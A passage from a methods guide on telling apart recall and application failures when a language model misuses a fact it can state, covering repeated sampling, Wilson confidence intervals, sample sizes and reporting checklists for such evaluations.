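| Right | wrong | wrong, after stating the right figure | right | Undetermined | 2 |
| Right | wrong | right | wrong | Undetermined | 0 |
| Right | right | any | any | Undetermined | 5 |

The table has no row for facts that the model can state but can't complete in the source text. Calderon and colleagues found this pattern in fewer than 0.5% of cases, which they attribute mostly to chance and grading errors.

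Of the 54 errors, 24 are recall failures, 23 are application failures and 7 are undetermined. The model still got 24 answers wrong when given the fact, but it got one of those right when given the irrelevant statement, so that error may have been a chance slip. In the two cases where the model stated the right figure and still failed, the error fits the definition of an application failure. But the model answered correctly when the tester supplied the same figure, so the tester should rerun both cases before choosing a label.

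The 20 clear recall failures are still open to the selection objection, because asking for a boiling point also tells the model what to look for. The 23 application failures can be classified that way only if the problems are sound. The tester should have a person solve each problem with the supplied figure, and should also examine the model's wrong answers. If 17 of the 23 match the result of leaving out the subtraction, bad arithmetic on a correctly recalled figure is a good explanation for them.

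One run per condition is too few to support any of these individual labels. If the model solves a problem half the time whatever the prompt contains, the chance of the pattern wrong, wrong, right, right is 1 in 16. Among twenty such problems, one or two would look like in-problem recall failures and another one or two like application failures.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of a Llama model on 2,000 questions, using both single answers and ten samples per question. Comparing single answers flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those showed no reliable change in the samples. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Cacioli calculates that three samples per question would give scores with a reliability of 0.90. This measures how well the scores separate all 2,000 questions, many of which the models always got right or always got wrong.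 A question that a model gets right only some of the time needs more than three samples.

A workable rule is to run each problem eight times in each condition. The tester counts the problem as right in that condition if at least seven answers are right, wrong if at most one is, and undetermined otherwise. A problem that the model solves half the time has a 3.5% chance of counting as right in a given condition, and the same chance of counting as wrong. Testing 180 problems in four conditions takes 5,760 answers.

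### When the model may lack the belief

No row in the table supports the claim that the model lacks a belief, because each describes one problem. Failure across many different uses of the same fact would support that claim, if the model handles those uses well with other facts.

Slocum and colleagues tested implanted facts with practical tasks, questions about consequences and rough estimates. For ethanol, the tester could have the model write control software for a still, ask whether hot water at 85 °C is enough to run it, and ask how long a tank would take to reach boiling. Suppose the tester writes twelve such tasks and adapts each one to methanol, acetone and benzene, whose boiling points the model can also state. If the model succeeds on 1 of the 12 ethanol tasks and 33 of the 36 adapted tasks, it can evidently do the reasoning, and something is wrong with the way it holds the ethanol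 fact. If it succeeds on only 10 of the 36, the tasks are too hard for it, and the ethanol failures are weak evidence about whether it believes the fact.

The wrong answers may show what the model believes instead. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief could account for many different outputs. In one setting, they gave models 500 patient records and asked 16 questions about each, including how likely kidney disease was, whether to order a test and whether to accept a bet. They inferred the model's degree of belief from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. Across this and two other settings, the predictions for the most capable models put pairs of outputs in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

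Those models were judging cases described in the prompt, so the result doesn't transfer directly to stored facts, but the method is easy to adapt. The tester could use six of the ethanol tasks to infer which boiling point the model seems to be using, then check whether that figure predicts its answers to the other six. If 100 °C predicts nearly all of them, the model acts as though ethanol boils at 100 °C, even though it recites 78 °C. If the answers fit no single boiling point, they aren't evidence that the model is using any particular one.

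Even the clear version of this pattern has another explanation. The model might hold the figure but, in Elga and Rayo's terms, have access to it only when someone asks. If the model gets most of the twelve tasks right when the boiling point is stated first, this description fits better than saying it lacks the belief.

Applying a fact successfully in many tasks doesn't prove that a model believes it either. Slocum and colleagues found that models given a false fact in their prompt applied it in practical tasks, but often abandoned it when another model argued against it.

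### How precise the numbers are

The failure rate is 54 out of 180, but another 180 liquids would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The *Wilson interval* suits small studies. For a share *p* of *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

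For the failure rate, *p* is 0.30 and *n* is 180, so the interval is 23.8% to 37.1%. The supplied fact repaired 30 of the 54 errors, and the interval for that share is 42.4% to 68.0%.

The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same limits here, but it is unreliable when *n* is small or the share is near 0 or 100%. If a fact repaired 20 out of 20 errors, the simple interval would be 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would be 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that in simulated tests of 100 questions, simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

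The example can't show whether recall or application failures are more common. Recall failures account for 24 of the 54 errors and application failures for 23, and both shares have intervals of roughly 30% to 58%.

The control is imprecise too. Five repairs out of 54 are compatible with an underlying rate between 4% and 20%, or about 2 to 11 repairs. Xu and colleagues show that a single control run can mislead. They gave an unchanged model 128 tries at each of a set of competition math problems, then repeated the test. Of 25 problems it had never solved in the first round, it solved 7 at least once in the second. Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven, but across 110 such comparisons, 5.8% of the unsolved problems still counted as newly solved under the stricter rule.

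To estimate a share near one half to within a margin *m*, the tester needs about z²/4m² errors. The next table converts that number of errors into a number of facts, using the example's 90% pass rate and 30% failure rate.

| What the tester wants to estimate | Errors needed | Applied problems | Facts to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, within 10 points | 96 | 320 | about 360 |
| Three shares at once, each within 10 points | 143 | 477 | about 530 |
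| One share, within 5 points | 384 | 1,280 | about 1,420 |

(The middle row uses a larger *z*, 2.39, because with three intervals there are three chances to miss.)

So a reasonably stable split of errors into recall, application and undetermined takes a little over 500 facts. A better model makes fewer errors, so the same split would take more facts, about 1,600 at a 10% failure rate.

Writing several problems for each fact is an easier way to get more errors, but it adds less information than it seems to. If the tester had written three problems for each of 60 facts, and results for the same fact were moderately correlated (0.5), the 180 problems would give only about as much information as 90 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this correlation by resampling whole questions along with all their paraphrases. It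 also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's answers to a given question from the noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the noise in the answers, but that can still help a lot when a tester compares two conditions on the same problems. Wang gives the example of comparing two models on 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, a difference would have to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging many answers lowers that threshold to 2–4 points.

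### What a report should state

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends giving the number of questions, the number of clusters of related questions, and the standard error of each score. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency, warns that common reports rest on unstated assumptions and confuse different notions of performance. In the example, "30%" could mean the failure rate on these 180 liquids or on liquids in general. A report on a diagnosis like this one should state:

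- the details recommended earlier for the recall check, such as the model version, the pass rule and the results of the guessing control
- whether written reasoning was on at each stage
- how the tester chose the facts and problems, including whether any model's earlier failures influenced the choice, as they did in Kim and colleagues' study
- the exact wording of the problems and every added statement
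- the number of problems per fact and of answers per problem in each condition
- the conditional failure rate, with its interval and the method used to calculate it
- repairs and new errors for each condition as separate counts, including those for a plain rerun or an irrelevant statement
- how many errors fell into each row of the decision table, including the undetermined ones
- who or what graded the answers, how often a second grader agreed, and how many answers neither could grade
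- the errors that remained with the fact supplied, with the model's actual answers and the result of checking that each problem is solvable
- for a sample of the problems the model got right, the results on paired versions where the fact does not matter
- whether the intervals describe these problems only or others of the same kind
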